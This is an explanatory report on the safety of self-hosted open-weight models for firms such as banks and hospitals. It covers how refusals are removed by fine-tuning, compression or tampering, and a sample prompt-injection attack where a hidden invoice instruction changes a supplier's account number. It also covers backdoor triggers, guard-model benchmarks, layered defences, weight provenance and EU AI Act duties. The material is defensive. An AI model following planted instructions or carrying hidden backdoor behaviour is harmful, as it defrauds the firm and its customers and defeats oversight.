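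The product therefore stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the original models, whatever their size. If removing the safeguards made every model fully compliant, the smallest would score 0.55 and the largest 0.85. Tests with the safeguards in place would miss this increase with size entirely, which is the main reason for tampering evaluations such as OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. The Qwen2.5 family followed the same pattern. However, the questions are only a proxy for the ability to cause harm, and the results cover only two model families.

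Altered models are also easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given around the end of 2025, Casper reported finding about 7,000 with a simple search. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards, and 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to such models. These counts used different methods, so they don't establish a trend. The 2026 figure includes repeated copies of the same model, since 8,164 of the repositories hold compressed copies and only 3,471 hold original altered models.

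As with other misuse by strangers, this matters much more to society than to a bank's deployment. The bank's main risk is downloading the wrong copy. A firm with modest hardware will often look for a compressed version, and compressed copies make up two-thirds of the repositories in the 2026 count. The firm should get the compressed file from the developer or compress the developer's original itself.

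### Making safeguards harder to remove

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model so that it behaves well with its current weights. Tamper-resistant training tries to make it behave well after someone has changed them. One version works like this:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for a few steps on harmful examples, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage.
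4. Train the original on ordinary tasks as well, so that it stays useful, and repeat.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

U(θ) + λ · H(attack(θ))

where U is the model's error on ordinary tasks, H is the harmfulness of the attacked copy, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. The weakness is in the word "attack", because the training covers only the attacks that the developer simulates.

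Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most, according to Casper and colleagues. For comparison, each LoRA run in Cao and colleagues' study took 200 steps. An attacker may therefore need little more training than a bank would use to customise the model.

Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness. TAR, a method that uses this kind of simulated attack, lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B by 0.12, but the model's general knowledge score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18, a loss few firms would accept. The team also rebuilt seven published defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

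A tuned version of one defence cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in one model against a much weaker attack, which used only 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. An attack this weak is closer to what might happen by accident if a few bad examples got into a bank's training data. Such defences may be more useful against a firm's own mistakes than against attackers.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

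Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so anyone who removes the refusals can use it. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out by removing documents on the hazardous subject before pre-training. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take far more work than removing the refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested filtering knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of pre-training data. Models trained on the filtered data resisted thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Casper, who worked on the study, described this as roughly ten times the resistance of earlier methods applied after pre-training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

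Casper and colleagues also describe the limits of filtering. The filter removed many harmless documents, so a hospital would want to check a filtered model's knowledge of ordinary infectious disease. The filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. One technique blocked this at first, but not after tampering. Filtering was also ineffective in gpt-oss, and in other studies it did little to stop toxic language or remove knowledge of narrow scientific topics. It seems to work best when a developer can leave a whole field out of the training data.

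Hacking is hard to leave out of a model's training because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming and defence. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model's predecessor scored 33%, so the filtered model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

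### What to test again

The experiments suggest different priorities for re-testing after each kind of change.

| Change | Main danger | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including a repeat run on the same data | Refusals collapse, by an amount that varies between runs | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that look risky, and the firm's own cases |
| New compressed weights | Refusals rise or fall while quality holds steady | The same prompts on the original and the compressed file, then the firm's own cases |
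| A more compressed cache | Refusals collapse at very low precision | Refusals at the exact server setting, with documents as long as those in real use |
| Pruning | Jailbreaks work more often and ability falls | Jailbreaks and ability together |
| Merging | The result inherits weaknesses from either model | Varied jailbreaks, and the origin of every component |
| A new copy of the same model | Someone has altered it | The file's hash against the developer's, then a short refusal test |

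A short test can detect the worst losses of safeguards. If fine-tuning has raised a model's compliance with harmful requests to 34%, the chance that it will refuse 20 independent harmful requests in a row is only about 1 in 4,000. If compliance has risen to only 5%, the model would still refuse all 20 more than a third of the time, so the short test is useful only for rejecting a bad version early.

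Smaller changes require a paired comparison, in which the firm gives both versions the same prompts and counts how many answers changed in each direction. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B, 54 of the 400 prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way. If compression had no overall effect, the two numbers would be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The totals matter more than any single answer, because in another of Kaya's tests the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, whose overall rates hardly moved.

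*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) introduces 201 legal prompts and 142 financial ones because standard safety tests for law and finance are scarce. By the rule of three, a model that passed all 142 financial prompts could still have a failure rate of up to about 2%. Few of the studies of altered models measure ordinary errors, so a hospital that compresses its discharge-letter tool has to rerun the full allergy test.

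### Repairing a fine-tuned model

If a fine-tuned model fails, the firm can go back to the original or try a repair. Several methods have worked in experiments:

- **During training.** The *RefusalGuard* method limits changes to the internal patterns that produce refusals. On maths data, it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA, with competitive maths scores.
- **Merging selected layers afterwards.** *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a method that adjusts only some of the fine-tuned layers. It restored safety after training on maths and medical questions. On maths, the repaired Llama-3.1 was less harmful than the original model and, at 78.5%, more accurate than the unrepaired one.
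- **Merging the whole model.** *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that combining the weights from before and after fine-tuning often kept both the original safety and the new skill.

The third is the easiest for a small team to try, since it needs only two sets of weights, both of which the firm already has. But Ma and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence on the safety of merged models comes from fixed lists of harmful requests, so a firm should also test a repaired model with varied jailbreaks. Their own repair method removes some of the damage from a merge but doesn't help when the base model was easy to jailbreak. In that case the firm would probably do better to start from a different model.

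## Can the deploying firm's own safeguards close the gap?

A firm that can't fix a model's weights can still build checks around the model. The residual safety gap is the set of failures that get past both the developer's training and the firm's checks. Checks can shrink this gap a lot when the danger is a harmful request or an unauthorised action. They do much less to prevent errors like an allergy missing from a patient summary, unless the firm builds a check for that specific error.

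### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a clerk asks the bank's self-hosted assistant to process the fraudster's invoice, which contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's account number. Access control confirms that the clerk has logged in and may handle invoices. An input check screens the clerk's request, which is harmless. The system then retrieves the invoice and the supplier's record, using only files the clerk may open. The hidden text enters the system at this step, so a detector for planted instructions has its best chance of catching it then.

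If the detector misses the instruction, the model may follow it, and the output check probably won't flag "I have updated the supplier's details". Limits on actions are a stronger defence. If ordinary software outside the model blocks any change of account number until a second employee approves it, the fraud can fail even when the model has followed the instruction. That employee has to phone the supplier on a number already on file, because approving the change without checking it adds no protection. Afterwards, the bank can use the log to search for other invoices with the same text.

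| Layer | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Strangers, and staff acting outside their job | An authorised user with bad intentions or a poisoned document |
| Input check | Openly harmful requests | Disguised requests, and text that arrives later in documents |
| Retrieval limits | Records that this user shouldn't see | Errors and planted instructions in permitted documents |
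| The model's training | Most plainly harmful requests | Requests that the model no longer refuses after fine-tuning or compression |
| Output check | Harmful answers, however innocent the request looked | A fluent answer that leaves something out |
| Limits on actions | Payments, deletions and changes beyond what the firm allows | Bad advice that a person carries out |
| Human review | Errors that show up against the source document | Errors that a hurried or trusting reviewer overlooks |
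| Logging | Repeated failures | The first failure |

A discharge summary that omits the patient's penicillin allergy contains nothing harmful for a guard model to find. A short program could catch many such omissions by comparing each summary with the allergies in the patient's structured record and holding back any summary that leaves one out. The program would miss an allergy that a doctor had typed only into the letter, so the nurse's check would still matter.

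### How a guard model applies a written policy

Many guard models sort text into fixed categories such as violence or fraud. Some newer ones accept a policy in plain language. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one from the French developer Mistral. The firm supplies an instruction on how strict to be, a yes/no question, and the text to check. The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", which become a score between 0 and 1:

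s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

A bank might ask the guard, "Does this reply promise that a loan will be approved?" If z_yes is 1.5 and z_no is 0.5, the score is 0.73, and the guard flags the reply because the score exceeds the usual threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reduce false alarms but would also let this reply through, so the bank should choose the threshold using its own examples.

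Mistral paired the same text with different questions to train the guard to apply the question rather than flag anything unpleasant. For a message about arson, for example, the guard should output "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about a neighbouring category.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard generates written reasoning about a policy before it labels the text. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends the model for classification, not for conversations with users. The model has no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) points out, so the firm has to write one. Any published score therefore partly reflects the tester's policy.

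Policies with exceptions are hard for models to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the whole list right 38.6% of the time. With about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions, it did so 2.0% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the closed model GPT-5.5. This is a strict measure, since a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake made the whole list count as wrong.

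When the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, with its relevant context, the figure rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A bank should therefore probably split its compliance manual into short questions, each with its own exceptions. This takes work, and 29 rules would then require 29 checks per conversation.

### What tests of guard models have found

Many published scores for guard models come from the companies that make them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. Its tests on requests used 1,100 harmful examples and 300 harmless ones. The table shows its results for five open guard models.

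| Guard model | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | False alarms on requests | False alarms on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting (Alibaba) | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 93.1% | 91.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 89.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (NVIDIA) | 87.6% | 87.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
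| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 70.4% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The guard's settings also affect how much it catches. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the strict setting counts as harmful. With the loose setting, it would have caught only 82.3% of the harmful requests. A firm may not need a specialised guard, because the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% when the researchers asked it whether each request was harmful, though it took nearly four times as long as Qwen3Guard.

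The false-alarm rates in the table are too favorable because the researchers left out borderline content. Rival developers, who have an interest in the outcome, report much worse results on other material. In *Semalith v1.4* (2026), Granite Guardian flagged 54.9% of 532 items labeled safe in a public dataset. Semalith's own classifier flagged 47.4% of them, so some of the labels may be debatable. *Exstill* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models. A toxicology ward sends many borderline requests, so it will probably have a higher false-alarm rate than those in the table.

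Mistral released its Shieldstral guard in August and published its own scores for it and competing guards in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both averaged 84.9%. On policies unlike those in Shieldstral's training, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%, NVIDIA's newer Nemotron-3.5 91.8% and Shieldstral 91.3%, according to The Decoder. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a comparison by another rival, Nemotron-3.5 averaged 80.2, below Qwen3Guard 8B at 83.6.

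**Disguised attacks.** Guards that specialise in jailbreaks tend to react to the disguise rather than the request inside it. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks in Waibl and colleagues' tests but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. Of 19 systems, 17 caught fewer than half of the requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters. Planted instructions were easier to detect. PIGuard, a small detector that runs locally, caught 92.1% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts, so it seems reasonable for screening the bank's invoices. But the tests didn't cover agents or long conversations.

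General-purpose guard models often miss breaches of financial regulations. *FinGuard* tested them on 1,020 Chinese-language exchanges labelled by financial experts. Qwen3Guard's strict setting scored an F1 of 35.5 on customers' requests and 73.5 on answers, while Llama Guard 3 scored 23.9 and 28.9. A guard that the researchers trained on the regulations scored 90.2 and 85.4.

They then trained their guard on ten unfamiliar policy documents and tested it on 100 queries that broke those policies. Its F1 score rose from 68.4 to 93.6, which works out to 52 queries caught before the training and 88 after. This is encouraging for a bank with its own rulebook, but the test contained no acceptable queries, so it can't show whether the training also increased false alarms.

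**Other languages.** *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on conversations in English and ten African languages. When both the conversation and the policy were in an African language instead of English, F1 fell from 97.3 to 78.3 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and from 95.1 to 52.0 for the larger one. With the policy kept in English, they scored 84.9 and 81.5. Qwen3Guard fell from 63.7 to 41.8 and Llama Guard 3 from 50.2 to 37.6, though both started low partly because they apply their own categories. The conversations were machine-translated, so results on real ones could differ.

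Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0*, lists 12 languages, none native to sub-Saharan Africa. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's language performance as a chatbot, not as a classifier. So a hospital whose patients write in Hausa or Igbo has to test its guard model in those languages.

### The arithmetic of layers

If a model fails on a share f of risky requests and the guard catches a share d of those failures, the share that remains is

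f × (1 − d)

If a model fails on 2% of requests and the firm's guard catches 90% of those failures, failures still get through on 0.2% of requests. If the guard catches only 60% of this particular model's failures, the rate is 0.8%, four times as high.

The lower figure is plausible even for a guard that scores 90% on a benchmark. A guard that catches 95% of blunt requests and 40% of disguised ones would score 89.5% on a benchmark with nine blunt requests for every disguised one. But the model already refuses most of the blunt requests. If 13 of its 20 failures in 1,000 risky requests were disguised ones, the guard would catch only about 12 of the 20. The firm therefore has to measure d on its own model's failures. A second guard helps only to the extent that it catches failures the first one misses.

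A guard also can't rescue a bad model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, gave models 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them and a medical version, UltraMedical, to 61.2%. With a guard that caught 90% of its failures, UltraMedical would still give unsafe answers 6.1% of the time, nearly four times as often as the general model with no guard. (UltraMedical did better than its base model in Nakao and Takemoto's robot test, so the ranking depends on the task.)

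Li and colleagues also tested four guard models and found that they reduced some failures but often provided little safe help. A patient who asks about an overdose needs directions to emergency care, which a blocked reply doesn't provide.

Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of review work. A 1% rate on a million harmless requests blocks 10,000 of them, and reviewing those at two minutes each would take about 330 hours. If the same traffic includes 1,000 risky requests and the model fails on 20, a guard that catches 18 of those failures produces more than 550 false alarms for each failure it stops. Computing costs are small by comparison. Based on Waibl and colleagues' prices, screening a million requests with Qwen3Guard would cost about $130 one at a time, or $4 in batches.

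### Checking that the weights are genuine

A self-hosting firm needs to know that it has the file the developer released. Comparing hashes may not be enough, because someone who can replace a file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature is stronger because the developer signs the hash with a private key, and the firm checks the signature with a public key obtained elsewhere.

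*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes Sigstore, a system that replaces long-lived keys with short-lived certificates and records each signature in a public log. The log shows who signed a file, but not which site distributed it. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to a source cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). That paper is about compressed models, whose files don't match the developer's signature on the original weights. A bank can deal with this by verifying the original, compressing it in-house, and signing the result with its own key.

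A bill of materials lists what went into a system. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), a sample bill for a cancer-risk model records the file's hash, the source of the training data, the numerical precision and any compression. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that records hashes during training so that a verifier can later check the files for tampering.

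A firm that downloads an open model didn't see how it was trained, so it will often have to leave the training-data entry blank. It should also separate what it has checked from what the developer has declared. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that neither a signature nor a bill of materials should automatically count as proof that a system is safe.

### Hidden behaviour

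A correctly signed file can still contain a backdoor planted during training, and ordinary testing is very unlikely to find it. If the trigger is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers. A test of 30,000 letters, each containing 300 different three-word phrases, would cover at most nine million of them, or about one in 110,000. The rule of three doesn't help, because an attacker decides when to use the trigger. More training may not remove a backdoor either, just as it didn't fully remove the deliberate fault in DeepSeek-V3.1.

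Since the firm can't rule out a backdoor, it should limit the harm one could do. A model server with no route to the internet can't send patient records to a stranger directly, and a payment limit still applies if someone types the phrase that triggers the backdoor. For a few high-stakes decisions, the firm could compare the model's answer with one from an unrelated developer's model. None of these safeguards would reliably catch a backdoor that subtly worsens medical advice, which is a good reason to keep a clinician in charge of that advice.

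### Repairs, monitoring and incidents

Since no developer patches a self-hosted model, the firm needs a named person who looks for corrected versions and reports of new attacks. The firm also has to respond quickly, which hospitals rarely do. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

The firm can switch off the affected feature at once, or restore the previous weights if they don't have the same fault. If its guard accepts written policies, staff can also quickly add a rule without retraining, but they should first test the rule on the known failures and on harmless requests. The permanent repair takes longer because the firm has to repeat its fine-tuning, compression and safety tests on the corrected weights.

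Staff who monitor a tool by reviewing random samples of its answers can take weeks to find a rare failure. If the tool fails once in 1,000 answers and staff review 200 answers a week, they have an 18% chance of seeing a failure in a given week and an 86% chance of seeing one within ten weeks. They would probably find failures sooner by also reviewing answers that scored just below the guard's threshold and drafts that clerks rewrote heavily.

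For each answer, the log should record the hash of the weights, the settings, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the guard's score and any action taken. A firm that has kept the same weights can then replay an incident, though it may need many runs if the output is random. These logs contain patient or customer data and need the same protection as the original records.

An incident plan should name who can stop the system at night, who traces the people affected, and who informs the developer. The developer may have no duty to respond, but other hospitals using the same weights might learn of the fault only if the developer warns them.

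### Who should host their own model?

A large bank with security engineers on call, people who can retrain models, and independent validators can maintain its own safeguards. The control and evidence it gains from self-hosting may well justify the expense. A small hospital with two IT staff can install a guard model in an afternoon, but it probably can't investigate an incident at three in the morning or retest a corrected model within days.

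A managed host runs open weights on a customer's behalf, handling the servers and much of the maintenance. The customer still chooses the model and can move it elsewhere. But managed hosting doesn't necessarily include safeguards, as Agarwal's test of unfiltered Kimi K3 on Together's servers showed. The contract should specify the exact model file and precision, who runs the guard model, and a deadline for reporting incidents, and it should require notice before changes. Managed hosting also sends records off-site, which defeats the purpose for a hospital that chose open weights to keep them in-house.

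A closed service comes with the developer's safeguards, some of which aren't sold separately. Waibl and colleagues couldn't include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in their comparison because other firms can't install them around their own models. A closed service is therefore the better choice for many smaller firms with a public chatbot, if they may send their data to the developer and can accept its timetable for changes.

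The decision also depends on how much the tool can do. Even a small hospital could reasonably self-host a tool that drafts discharge summaries, if the tool can't take actions and a nurse checks every draft against the original letter. But the same hospital shouldn't self-host a chatbot that advises patients overnight.

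## Which laws and certificates apply to an open model today?

Neither the EU nor the United States requires anyone to certify an open-weight model before publishing it. EU law places light duties on most open developers and much heavier ones on whoever builds a model into a system for lending, hiring or medical care, but the heavier duties don't start until December 2027. The US federal government's pre-release reviews of some closed models are voluntary and mostly secret. The certificates that vendors and hospitals can already show cover organisations, security controls or finished products, and none certifies that a set of weights is safe.

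### What the EU asks of an open model's developer

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many systems. A system is the product around the model, such as a chatbot or a loan tool. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many, so nearly every chat model a bank would consider qualifies.

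The developer's duties depend on the licence and on whether the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models.

| Duty of the model's developer | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
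| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations with adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the third column, a model needs a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and can't charge for the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a dual licence, free for some users and paid for commercial ones, counts as charging. So does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. Meta's Llama licences would probably fail the test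 because they make companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for separate permission, although no bank is likely to reach that number.

The Commission's test is still weaker than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires a fuller account of the training data.

The Commission justifies the exemption partly by saying that openness provides transparency. This is reasonable for the architecture, which anyone can read from the published files. But the documentation that developers must otherwise give to firms building on a model also covers its intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. Nobody can work those out from the weights. The exemption therefore frees developers from providing some of the documents a regulated firm most needs, and a bank may be entitled to more information from a developer with a restrictive licence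 than from one with a permissive licence.

**Systemic risk.** The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because publishing the weights helps people understand a very capable model but doesn't make it less dangerous, and it lets other people remove the model's refusals. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

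A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Kimi K2 has 32 billion and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the limit. One of the strongest open models of 2025 therefore escaped the presumption. For a model like that, unless the Commission designates it, the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't require the developer to run any safety tests at all.

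Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the Commission's Code of Practice or by other means. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A signature is evidence of what a developer has promised, but it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Kimi K2, released in July 2025, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

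Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amendment that added the ban, lists refusal training, filters and data cleaning among the possible safeguards. They should withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". What a provider must do about misuse after release also depends on how it released the system, and the amendment gives open-source release as an example. A provider would presumably have to prevent simple jailbreaks, but not retraining of the weights to remove the safeguards. The text doesn't settle whether a provider must prevent removal by a few minutes of cheap fine-tuning.

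### When does fine-tuning make a firm a provider?

The Act places most duties on the "provider". Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes an open model becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a bank trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 old loan files of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 600 million tokens. The developer had trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama-3.1-8B. Compute for the same model rises in proportion to tokens, so the bank would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many, to reach a third of the developer's compute.

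Many developers don't publish their training compute. For these cases, Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The bank's run takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is still less than a thousandth of the lower threshold. Even a firm that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

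The third-of-compute test measures how much compute a modification uses, which is a poor guide to safety. Fine-tuning on a small, harmless dataset can badly weaken a model's refusals, but the Act doesn't treat the result as a new model, so nobody takes on a model developer's duties because of it.

A firm can also become a model's provider without training anything. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a developer that first supplies a model outside the EU generally remains its provider when a customer builds it into a product for the EU market, but the customer becomes the provider if the developer has clearly excluded that use. Tencent has released some of its Hunyuan models under licences that don't apply in the EU, so a firm that overlooked this clause and built one into an EU product could breach the licence and take on the provider's legal duties.

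Most banks and hospitals are much more likely to become the provider of an AI system than of a model. A firm that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if only its own staff use it.

| Role | Example | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an ordinary open model | A developer that publishes weights under a free licence | Copyright policy and training summary |
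| Provider of an open model with systemic risk | A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP | All the model duties, including evaluations and incident reports |
| Light modifier | A bank that fine-tunes on its loan files | No model duties |
| Heavy modifier | A company that uses over a third of the original compute | Documentation of its own changes |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The same bank, once it puts the model into a lending tool | Risk management, data quality, documentation, testing and conformity assessment |
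| Deployer of a high-risk system | A lender that buys the finished tool | Use within the instructions, human oversight, monitoring and logs |

### High-risk systems and the new dates

The Act also exempts free and open-source *systems*, but the exemption doesn't cover a system that someone places on the market or puts into service as high-risk. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, in sensitive fields such as credit scoring, recruitment and education. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

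The July amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for the first group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of standards and guidance, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text has fixed dates. The duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

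A provider that lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying identical units without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030.

A bank that launches its lending tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes it could avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. Open weights make this easy because no developer can withdraw the model. But the bank would have a reason to delay replacing a model with known faults, since the replacement might count as a significant change.

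**Standards.** The Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, it requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The European standards bodies have been slow. Their first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so in October 2025, and nine months later the EU gave the delay in standards as a main reason for postponing the dates. The July amendment also tells the Commission to ask for standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law, so that a device maker would not have to follow two sets. The Commission must publish guidelines for high-risk products by 1 August 2027 and guidance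 on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. If the monitoring guidance comes out on that last day, a bank will have only three months to act on it before its duties begin.

Even finished standards may not say how many missed allergies a hospital should accept.

### A bank that scores loan applicants

A French bank might fine-tune an open model on its old loan files to build a tool that reads an applicant's bank statements and covering letter and rates the risk from 1 to 10. A loan officer would see the rating and decide whether to lend.

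**Classification.** Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk under Annex III, although detecting financial fraud isn't. The exception for systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks doesn't cover rating an applicant from financial records, because that is profiling and the exception never applies to systems that profile people. A tool that only copied the salary from a payslip into a form might qualify, but the bank would still have to document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database.

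The bank assesses conformity itself. The July amendment confirms that, among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The bank checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that products on the EU market carry, and registers the system. For much of the quality management, it can rely on the governance that banking law already requires.

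So the bank that built and tested the tool, and wants to use it, also decides whether it passes. The bank could get closer to independent validation by giving the assessment to staff who had no part in the project, as the old US model risk guidance expected. National authorities can inspect the tool later. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider, or its corporate group, also made the underlying model, but this bank is unrelated to the model's developer. According to the law firm Cooley, national authorities keep the main responsibility for financial institutions in any case.

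The bank has to document the whole system, including a model it didn't make. If the model's licence qualifies as free and open-source and the model is below the systemic-risk limit, the bank can count on very little documentation from the developer.

| What the bank has to show | What the developer must publish | What the bank can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| The origin of the data and its likely biases | A summary of the training content | Document its own loan files and test for unequal treatment |
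| How the model works | Weights, architecture and usage information | Record the exact file, settings and prompts |
| What the model is suitable for | Only what the usage information covers | Set the tool's limits from its own tests |
| Accuracy | Nothing | Compare ratings with repayment on past loans |
| Resistance to manipulation | Nothing | Plant instructions in test applications |
| Faults found after release | Nothing | Watch for corrected versions and outside reports |

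The bank knows which past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. Good results on past loans are therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on applicants unlike those the bank used to accept. An applicant could also realistically manipulate the model by hiding a sentence in a covering letter that instructs it to give a low risk rating.

To test for unequal treatment, the bank can start with matched applications. The July amendment also lets providers of high-risk systems use real sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. The bank would have to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

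Article 25 of the Act partly addresses the missing contract. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to set out, in a written agreement, the information and technical help the provider needs. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components but explicitly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption, so the developer of an open model may still have to reach an agreement with the bank. But the bank only downloaded the model, and a developer outside the EU may not even have a representative there for the bank to contact. It is hard to see how the bank would enforce the requirement, and it would be unwise to plan on receiving the information or help.

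A bank that wants more information can choose a different model, such as one whose developer publishes its training data, as the Swiss consortium behind Apertus does, or one with systemic risk, whose developer must provide full documentation. It can also contract with a company to support an open model, though that company may know no more about the training data than the bank does.

If the bank substantially modifies the tool after launch, it has to assess conformity again. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. It isn't clear how far this exception applies to a bank that retrains a frozen model every quarter, but the bank should repeat its tests after each retraining anyway.

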